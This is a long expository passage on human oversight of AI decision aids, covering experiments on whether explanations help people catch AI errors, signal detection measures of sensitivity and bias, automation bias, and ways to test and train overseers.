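Miller recommends his approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that people may dislike the extra effort, or ignore the evidence as they often ignore explanations. The approach suits a radiologist, who has to make her own diagnosis anyway, much better than an officer who reviews hundreds of loan recommendations a day. Without the recommendations, the officer would have to make every decision herself.

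## Do explanations help people catch AI errors?

A loan officer who reviews hundreds of AI recommendations a day will accept most of them, so her usefulness depends on which ones she rejects. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help people in her position. The results are easy to misread because an explanation can change how many outputs people accept without helping them spot the wrong ones.

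### Sensitivity and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate these two effects. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. An overseer's sensitivity is how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones. Her response bias is her general leaning towards accepting or rejecting them.

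Let H be the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and F the share of right outputs she rejects. Sensitivity, written d′, and response bias, written c, are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84 percent lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

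The formulas come from a simple model in which each output makes the overseer more or less suspicious. Her suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another for wrong outputs, equally wide but centred d′ standard deviations higher. She rejects an output when her suspicion passes a threshold, which is c standard deviations above the midpoint between the two centres. The centre for wrong outputs is therefore d′/2 − c above the threshold, so z(H) = d′/2 − c. The centre for right outputs is d′/2 + c below it, so z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

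A d′ of zero means the overseer is as likely to reject a right output as a wrong one. She leans towards accepting outputs if c is positive and towards rejecting them if c is negative.

Suppose two coordinators check the referral-letter tool, which marks 95 percent of letters correctly. The strict one rejects 84 percent of the wrong marks and 50 percent of the right ones, while the lenient one rejects 50 and 16 percent respectively. Both have a d′ of about 1, but c is −0.5 for the strict coordinator and 0.5 for the lenient one. The strict coordinator makes the correct decision on 52 percent of letters and the lenient one on 82 percent. An explanation that made the strict coordinator behave like the lenient one would raise her accuracy by 30 percentage points but reduce the number of errors she catches from 42 to 25 in every thousand letters.

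Leniency is not always a fault. In this model, the best threshold is

c = (1/d′) × ln [ (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of rejecting a right one ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one) ]

The tool produces 19 right marks for every wrong one. If accepting a wrong mark is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the bracket equals 1 and the best c is zero. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best c for a coordinator with a d′ of 1 is about 2.9, which means accepting almost everything.

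Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. If April's low ranking was accurate but based on her race, rejecting it would count as catching an error under one standard and as a false alarm under another.

### The average effect of explanations

Most experiments report accuracy instead of d′ and c. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options, such as whether a review was genuine. Haag measured the effect as a standardised mean difference (SMD), the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

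People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, with a standardized mean difference of 0.52 (4,589 participants). But that gain includes the benefit of the advice itself. Adding explanations to the advice improved performance by only 0.09 over advice alone (7,706 participants). If individual scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, explanations would raise average accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points.

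Even that may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking at problems such as unclear randomisation and participants excluded after the fact. The SMD was 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. The low-risk result was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). It is compatible with no effect or a small benefit, but not with a large average benefit.

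The type of explanation made no clear difference. The standardized mean difference (SMD) was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and gaps of that size could easily be due to chance. A few unusual results accounted for most of the variation among studies comparing advice with and without explanations, so explanations may still help or harm in particular settings.

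We can't tell from Haag's figures whether people caught more errors. The gain of 0.09 could have come just from people accepting more advice from systems that were usually right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had already noticed this problem in earlier research. In one study they cite, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 51 percent accuracy, the AI system alone with 87 percent, and the two together with 75 percent. When the system is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them defer to it will improve their scores.

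Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People with AI help outperformed both people alone and the system alone on all three tasks. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the system's confidence. They tended to raise people's accuracy when the system was right and lower it when the system was wrong, because people accepted more of its recommendations either way, which in signal detection terms is mainly a change in response bias.

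Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments comparing people working with AI to people and AI working alone. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (a standardised mean difference of −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

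How good people were at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments that the review describes, the AI system was right 73 percent of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the system, which was worse than the system alone. On the birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the system. The review suggests that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system.

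*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later review by the same researchers that AI agents keep up to date, reports results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. Again, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (SMD 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (SMD −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations. That does not contradict Haag, because it is a comparison between different studies, which may also differ in their tasks and in how good the AI was. It also concerns overall performance, which can improve without people catching more errors.

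### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Reasoning traces make the same problem worse, because they can look like a careful person's working even when the answer is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people judge answers they would struggle to check. They gave each participant, a high-school graduate, eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered all eight, four of them wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgment.

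The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it. A fourth saw an argument for the answer, which a second model wrote afterwards. The fifth saw arguments both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues report how often people accepted right and wrong answers, and those rates are enough to work out d′ and c:

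| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Right answers rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports a weaker conclusion. People who saw the trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw both sides (d′ of 0.57 and 0.54), but they were more willing to accept answers. If they had kept the same sensitivity but been as strict as the two-sided group, they would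 have rejected about 54 percent of the wrong answers and 32 percent of the right ones, almost exactly the two-sided group's rates.

People who saw two-sided arguments and people who saw the summary both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, although the paper describes two-sided arguments as the only condition where this happened. Of the answers people accepted, 47 percent were wrong in the group that saw only the answer, compared with 41 to 44 percent in the other groups.

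Two-sided arguments may still be the better choice for an overseer. Both groups judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, but the two-sided group accepted fewer wrong answers, and accepting a wrong answer is usually a more serious mistake than rejecting a right one. It is unclear whether the arguments against an answer helped people find its faults or only made them more cautious. If they only made people more cautious, a plain warning might work as well and give them much less to read.

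The sample is too small to settle this. Each condition produced about 200 judgments. Even the largest gap in sensitivity, between the trace and no explanation, has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, and accounting for repeated judgments by the same person would widen it. The differences in leniency could also be due to chance. An experiment would need about 80 people per condition to have a good chance of detecting a gap in d′ of 0.4, and far more to detect a difference between the trace and two-sided arguments.

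Participants' ratings suggest how a trace can mislead. They found the trace helpful for 56.5 percent of the answers, and accepted 87 percent of those. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36 percent. Yet the answers differed much less than this in quality. Working back from the reported accuracy, about 45 percent of the answers with a "helpful" trace were wrong, compared with about 56 percent of those with an "unhelpful" one. An unconvincing trace was a weak sign of a wrong answer, and people treated it as a strong one. (They gave the ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.)

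Other evidence on two-sided explanations is mixed. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues highlighted either only the words that supported the system's verdict on a beer review or the words for and against it. Highlighting both sides led people to accept fewer wrong verdicts, but slightly lowered their overall accuracy. The researchers then showed both sides only when the system was unsure, which did not significantly improve accuracy.

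The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues is more encouraging. Based on how often people disagreed with the model, those who saw its prediction and the evidence for it had a d′ of about 0.27. Those who saw the evidence for and against every price, but no prediction, had a d′ of about 0.63. The comparison is rough because the second group had no prediction to reject, but it suggests that balanced evidence can help people tell the model's errors from its correct predictions, not just make them more suspicious of it.

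### Passages, documents and written explanations

Unlike the participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment, many overseers have a source to check answers against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the details were plausible but false ones that the researchers had told a language model to produce.

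One group could open the full article. A second saw only the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant. The third saw an explanation written by a language model, which the instructions described as a different AI that would check the answer.

Overall accuracy was 86 percent with the full article, 83 percent with the passages and 81 percent with the explanation, and the differences were not statistically significant. People with explanations were the fastest, at 25 seconds per answer, compared with 33 for the passages and 46 for the full article. An organisation that looked only at speed and accuracy might well choose the explanations.

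People with explanations accepted 86.5 percent of the answers, although only about 70 percent were right. The article group accepted 71.5 percent and the passage group 64.7 percent. Combining these figures with the accuracy scores gives approximate values of H and F.

Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, in which half of the system's verdicts were wrong, allows a similar calculation. Everyone saw each verdict with a certainty score and could open the documents behind it. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and the rest saw no explanation.

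| Experiment | Display | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Irons and colleagues | Retrieved passages | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| Irons and colleagues | Explanation only | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents | 64% | 27% | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents and explanation of verdict | 61% | 24% | 1.0 | 0.22 |
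| Warren and colleagues | Documents and explanation of uncertainty | 68% | 29% | 1.0 | 0.05 |

In the first experiment, sensitivity (d′) was similar in all three groups, but people with explanations were far more lenient. They missed about 60 percent of the wrong answers, while people with passages missed about 19 percent. The estimates of sensitivity and leniency come from group averages, and d′ is unstable when F, the share of right answers people rejected, is close to zero. If people with explanations had rejected 3 percent of the right answers instead of 2 percent, their d′ would have been about 1.6. The difference in leniency is much too large for rounding to explain.

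The formula for the best threshold shows how much this leniency matters. When 70% of answers are right, the explanation group's threshold suits someone who thinks rejecting a right answer is about 3.5 times as bad as accepting a wrong one, a view few overseers should hold. The passage group's threshold suits someone who thinks accepting a wrong answer is about twice as bad as rejecting a right one.

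The conclusion changes if errors are rarer. If only 5 percent of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group's threshold would suit someone who considered a missed error a little more than twice as bad as a false alarm. That could be reasonable for a routine database but not for head scans, where a missed bleed can be many times worse than a second reading.

Warren and colleagues found that explanations did not make people rely more on the system's wrong verdicts, but did not help them tell wrong verdicts from correct ones either. People accepted 36 percent of the wrong verdicts with no explanation, 39 percent with an explanation of the verdict, and 32 percent with an explanation of the uncertainty. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the system's verdict.

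The explanations may have saved participants some reading. Of those who saw no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who saw one. The groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Some participants said that comparing the explanation with the documents helped them spot errors in the system's logic.

### What could account for the differences?

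The most likely reason is that explanations replaced the evidence in one experiment and accompanied it in the other. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who saw only an explanation had no article to compare it with. Warren and colleagues' participants could check any explanation against two short documents on the same screen, and all but three of the 208 opened at least one. This fits the argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. It also suggests that a display should not offer an explanation in place of its source, even if most users say the explanation is enough.

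People must also be able to reach the evidence easily. Warren and colleagues note that earlier studies gave people links to outside websites, and people followed them only 10 to 28 percent of the time. An overseer with a link to a 60-page file may in practice be closer to the explanation-only group.

The purpose of the explanation probably mattered too. Irons and colleagues asked a language model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. Participants therefore had reason to treat the text as an independent check, although it was closer to a one-sided argument for the answer. Warren and colleagues used explanations that pointed to particular parts of the documents, and edited them for consistency before showing them to anyone.

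The model in Irons and colleagues' experiment did not always follow its instructions, and for some wrong answers it explained why the answer was wrong. If it had done this for about 40 percent of the wrong answers, and participants had simply followed the explanations, the results would have been similar to those in the table. The d′ of 1.8 would then mostly reflect the second model's ability to find errors rather than the participants' ability. A hospital that measured its radiologists' sensitivity while they used such a display could mistake the software's ability to find errors for theirs.

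How much an explanation helps also depends on what people already know. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who said that they could not solve a problem judged only 47 percent of answers correctly without an explanation, and 57 to 59 percent with the trace, its summary or two-sided arguments. Someone who can barely judge an answer has more to gain from any relevant information than someone who can look the answer up in a news article. However, these subgroups are small, and 59 percent is still a poor result when guessing would give 50.

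The experiments also gave people different ways to reject an output. Palod and colleagues' participants had to call an answer right or wrong. Warren and colleagues' participants could choose to "do more research", which might be sensible even if they thought a verdict was probably right. Some of the 27 percent of right verdicts that they declined to use may therefore reflect caution rather than error, so their d′ of 1.0 isn't directly comparable with the others. Real overseers often do better to ask for a second opinion, and a test without that option could mismeasure their performance.

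Finally, people may need practice before explanations are useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. With explanations and this feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone (a standardised mean difference of 0.30, although the interval included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31).

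One plausible reason is that people have to see many explanations, and find out which answers were wrong, before they learn which features are warning signs. Participants who put too much weight on an unconvincing trace had little chance to learn to give it less. But none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so Berger and colleagues can't rule out that some other difference between the studies explains the result.

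Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. The loan officer eventually learns which of her approved borrowers defaulted, but never whether the people she refused would have repaid. Some other workers get better feedback. A radiologist can often find out from a later scan whether the software missed a bleed, and airport screeners learn at once whether they spotted a planted threat.

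## Why do people misunderstand what they are shown?

An overseer who never finds out which outputs were wrong can misread a display for years without noticing. Overseers can misread a display in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives. A radiologist who sees "no bleed" before she opens the scan may look for signs that the scan is clear, find some and stop. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgment, even when better information is available. It can make people act on a wrong recommendation without checking it (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system did not alert them (an error of omission).

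*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of them, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard risk categories using suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 percent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 percent, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Right suggestions probably improved accuracy, so the differences between these figures overstate how much wrong suggestions reduced it.

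Bond and colleagues had 30 physicians read recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Wrong automated diagnoses cut the cardiology fellows' accuracy from about 85 to 42 percent, and the other physicians' from 86 to 27 percent.

Experience seems to help less with omissions. In the mammogram study, inexperienced radiologists more often accepted a risk category that was too high, but all groups made similar numbers of errors of omission. Another study in the review found that people had more trouble noticing targets the AI had missed than its false alarms. This is a problem in the CT case, because the AI marks a spot for the radiologist to check when it raises a false alarm but not when it misses a bleed.

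An explanation can anchor people more strongly to an AI's judgment. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps of suspicious areas on mammograms. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the radiologists tended to over-diagnose, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

People anchor on their first impression of a system. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A vendor who starts radiologists' training with its software's most impressive catches may therefore make them worse at overseeing it.

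Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias in an experiment where people used an algorithm's scores to decide whether to end teachers' contracts. They found instead that participants were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a Dutch teacher had a similar score. A manager like Herbert might accept a biased recommendation because it fits his own stereotype, and a warning not to trust machines too much would not address that.

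### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also misjudge how much they have understood. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, in which participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They rated their understanding lower after writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, answering a question that required knowing the mechanism, and reading an expert's explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, procedures or the plots of films.

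One likely reason is that people who can name the parts of something assume they know how the parts work together. People also find it hard to tell what a complete understanding of a mechanism would involve, whereas they can easily tell whether they know a fact such as the capital of France.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who were using SHAP scores. Participants played private lenders on a loan website. A spreadsheet showed them 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each applicant's risk of default, and coloured each fact about the applicant according to how far it had raised or lowered the estimate. They could load more requests or invent their own. Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator and 107 did it alone online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at each stage:

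| Stage | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's estimates | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test asked people to predict the model's estimates for new applicants. They got 2.85 of the eight questions right with a moderator and 2.66 alone, compared with about 1.9 from guessing. So they had learned something, but much less than they thought. Struggling with the questions did not lower their ratings in either group. The online participants became noticeably less confident only when they saw their results.

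SHAP scores may be especially likely to create this illusion because they compress a model's interactions into one number per fact. An officer who knows that missed payments added 21 points to one applicant's risk may feel she knows how missed payments affect risk in general, although they would add a different amount for someone with a higher income.

The participants were mostly not AI specialists, and the online group spent an average of less than four minutes on the explanations. A loan officer would have far more practice. But Chromik and colleagues cite a study in which even data scientists took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them to find faults in the model.

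The falling ratings are weaker evidence than the test scores. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that trying to explain how a zipper works made people say they knew less about how snow forms. Some of the drop in ratings after people write an explanation may therefore come from a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap in their knowledge.

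### Reading in what the explanation leaves out

A person can understand everything an explanation states and still draw a false conclusion from it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports a study in which 200 people answered questions about what explanations stated and what they left unspecified. The explanations that people found easy to understand were also especially easy to misread, because people inferred things the explanations didn't cover. People who misread an explanation this way tended to be overconfident about it.

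Some of the same researchers give a medical example. A model predicts that a patient has a high risk of a heart attack, and feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction. A reader may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough to reduce the risk, which the scores do not show. If she instead sees a counterfactual showing that the prediction would change if the patient had lower blood pressure and exercised more, she may conclude that these two factors were the most important, although cholesterol was. Both explanations are accurate, but in each case she uses information meant for one question to answer another.

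A person who generalizes wrongly from an explanation of one case has a specific false belief and may act on it. For example, a loan officer who reads that one applicant's risk would have been 10 percent without his missed payments could start to treat missed payments as decisive for every applicant. In the illusion of explanatory depth, by contrast, a person has only a vague sense of knowing more than she does.

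### Long explanations and overload

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a language model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers to exam or trivia questions, each with the model's usual explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated how often a person would give a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who gives every right answer a higher estimate than every wrong one.

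People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Assuming the bell-curve model used for d′, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for people and about 1 for the models' probabilities. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations mostly failed to convey it.

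A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. The long explanations were about 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones were 24 to 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to the AUC as if it did.

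The models in these experiments are now old, and most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the content. When they overrode the model on the exam questions, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model's answers they rejected. An expert might learn more from the extra words. But overseers who judge unfamiliar material, or are too busy to follow the argument, are much like these participants, and the length of an explanation is a poor reason for them to be confident in it.

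Long explanations can also stop people from checking at all. One study in Romeo and Conti's review found that complex explanations took more mental effort to process, which left people more dependent on the advice. Simplifying explanations has risks too. In another study, very simple explanations made people more vulnerable to wrong recommendations than other formats did. In a third, recruiters who saw highly aggregated charts checked the AI's recommendations less, although their decisions were no worse.

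### When the system's state is misread

An overseer may also see the right information and not know what it implies about the system. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot flying had unintentionally turned off automatic airspeed control. He had selected an autopilot mode unsuitable for the approach, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. These actions put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer moved the levers to maintain speed.

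The pilots' main display showed the autothrottle mode, HOLD, and the airspeed, which fell to about 103 knots against a target of 137. The pilot believed that the autothrottle would keep the speed up, so he had little reason to watch for a drop. Even if he had read the word HOLD, he would have needed to know what the autothrottle does in that mode.

A small icon that reads "standby" could mislead a radiologist who has to tell a cleared scan from one that the software never analysed. A message such as "14 scans not analysed" would be harder to misunderstand because she would not have to work out what the software's state means for her.

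### Why ratings mislead

Overseers are unreliable judges of whether they understand a display, although asking them is the easiest way to check. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, so a survey of their confidence would have greatly overstated how much the explanations helped.

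People's ratings of their own understanding can also hide an improvement. *Better Together?* (2024) describes participants who said in interviews that explanations had improved their understanding, but who rated it the same as before. They had discovered how much there was to know, so they had raised their standard for "good understanding".

How much people say they trust an AI does not always predict whether they will rely on it. In a 2021 experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but still relied on it.

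Even a carefully built questionnaire has this weakness. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes as the most popular self-rating method, calculates awareness as

SART = U − (D − S)

U is how well people say they understand the situation, D is how much attention they say it demands, and S is how much attention they say they have to spare. A pilot who has not noticed that the autothrottle has stopped controlling speed may find the situation simple and stable. He will then report low demand and good understanding, and get a high score because he missed the problem.

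### Testing what people know

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is a more objective test. The tester runs a realistic simulation, freezes it at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks factual questions. The tester then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. In the CT case, the questions might be which scans the software has not yet analysed (perception), why it flagged the last one (comprehension), and which patient will wait too long if nobody changes the queue (projection).

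SAGAT's main drawback is that it interrupts the task to ask questions. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which used SAGAT to compare types of explanation, calls the test "highly intrusive", so it measured teamwork in a separate study. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) notes that these freezes are hard to build into real-world exercises. For example, a hospital can't blank its screens while patients wait. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, are studying whether recordings of brain activity could replace the questions, but with fewer than 30 people for each type of recording.

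SAGAT also tests what people remember, so an overseer who remembers little but knows where to look may score poorly. People who understand a situation may still make bad decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

One way to test whether people understand a system is to ask them to predict its next output, as Chromik and colleagues did with loans. But if a model is right 95 percent of the time, someone who knows the subject can predict most of its answers without knowing anything about the model. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using yes-or-no questions with no objectively right answer, such as moral dilemmas. A predictor received ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted the model's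 answer to a new one. Averaged over 12 topics, none of the explanation methods tested led to better predictions than giving no explanation.

In that study, GPT-4 predicted the outputs of small models, so the result is only indirect evidence about people. A more basic problem with using prediction to test oversight is that an overseer can predict a model's output without knowing whether it is right. An officer may know that the model will give a recent immigrant a high risk score but not that the score is too high. A bank should therefore ask its officers both what the model will do and whether it will be right.

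A third test compares people's confidence with their accuracy. The tester sorts their judgments into bands by stated confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of judgments in band b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the average confidence and the accuracy in that band. A large error means that people's confidence doesn't match their accuracy. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people with access to evidence or AI explanations had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even in the judgments they got wrong.

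A low calibration error is not enough, because an overseer also needs to be less confident when the output is wrong. The coordinator who checks referral letters could say that she is 95 percent sure of every mark. Since the tool is right 95 percent of the time, her calibration error would be zero, but her AUC would be 0.5 because her confidence would be the same for right and wrong marks.

The most direct test is to plant known errors in real work, as airport security does with fictional threats. This also gives an estimate of how many real errors get through. Suppose a bank plants 30 wrong recommendations among a loan officer's files, and she catches 18 of them (60 percent) along with 12 real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 20 real errors (12 ÷ 0.6), and she missed about eight.

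That condition is difficult to meet, because testers can only plant the kinds of error they already know about. The results also don't show why she missed an error. She may have overlooked the warning, misunderstood it or trusted the model more than her own reading, and each would need a different remedy. The bank must also withdraw every planted recommendation before anyone acts on it. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) describes a related test for teams, in which the tester adds obstacles to a scenario and watches how the team notices and responds to them together. This could reveal that two overseers each assume the other is dealing with the problem.

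### Judging first and other forcing methods

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to have the overseer judge the case before she sees the AI's answer. This preserves disagreements that anchoring would hide. In the earlier example, a radiologist who judged the scans on her own would disagree with the software on 140 of every 1,000 and be right on 45 of those, so she would have to look again at all 140 to find the software's 45 errors. If seeing the software's answers first led her to accept them on a third of those 45 scans, she would miss 15 more errors, because no disagreement would prompt her to look again.

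Asking people to decide before they see the AI's suggestion is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", changes to a display that make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two others in a 2021 experiment that Romeo and Conti describe. One of the others made people wait for the suggestion, and the other showed it only on request. They compared all three with ordinary displays that gave explanations or a measure of uncertainty, and with no AI at all.

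When the AI was wrong, people accepted its suggestion less often with the forcing functions than with the ordinary displays. When it was right, the two kinds of display worked about equally well. This suggests that the forcing functions made people more discerning as well as more suspicious. But people found the forcing functions more demanding, and trusted and preferred the ordinary displays. An organisation that let its staff choose the display might well end up with one that leads them to miss more errors.

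Later results are more mixed. Agudo and colleagues confirmed that people who saw the AI's answer first were more likely to go along with its errors. Cabitza and colleagues, who studied medical diagnosis, found that showing the AI's answer first improved accuracy, though it also made wrong advice more influential. When doctors judged first, some kept their initial opinion too readily after the AI contradicted it, and others trusted the AI too much in later cases after it had agreed with them.

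Judging cases before seeing the model's answer also takes time. A loan officer who spent two minutes doing this for each of 300 recommendations a day would need ten hours. Judging a random tenth of them first would take an hour and show the bank how often she disagrees with the model when it has not influenced her. Rushing the final decision can undo the benefit of judging first. Cao and colleagues found that people anchored more on the AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it, although they resisted it better on tasks that required more reasoning.

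### Training and better explanations

Training seems to work best when it gives people something specific to check. In Kupfer and colleagues' study of recruitment, telling people about possible errors in the AI made them check its recommendations more thoroughly, which improved their decisions. Emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect on how much they checked. Kücking and colleagues tested 210 nurses and physicians and found that those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with an AI system's false assessments of wounds. Training may not fully explain this result, because people who choose to specialise may differ in other ways. But Dikmen and Burns also found that giving non-experts subject knowledge made them rely less on wrong predictions.

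General knowledge about AI is less certain to help. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a moderate amount were the most likely to over-rely on AI, while those who knew very little tended to avoid it and those who knew a lot were the most balanced. An hour's introduction to machine learning could therefore make a radiologist more confident without making her better at finding missed bleeds. Spending the hour on examples of the software's real errors is more promising, though Nourani and colleagues' results suggest including its successes too, so that she does not learn to dismiss it.

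Designers can add a disclaimer against inferences that an explanation does not support, such as "these scores apply only to this patient". Xuan, Sokol and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that this is not enough, because an explanation leaves out too much to list and a disclaimer supplies none of the missing information. They propose pairing each explanation with a second one that supplies the information people are most likely to guess wrongly. In the heart attack example, the attribution would show that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, and the counterfactual would show which combination of changes would lower it.

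The two explanations should overlap enough for the reader to connect them, but not so much that the second is redundant. The idea is sensible, but Xuan and colleagues had not yet tested it on users, and they acknowledge that a complex pair of explanations could overload people. Overseers who already skim a single explanation may not read a second one.

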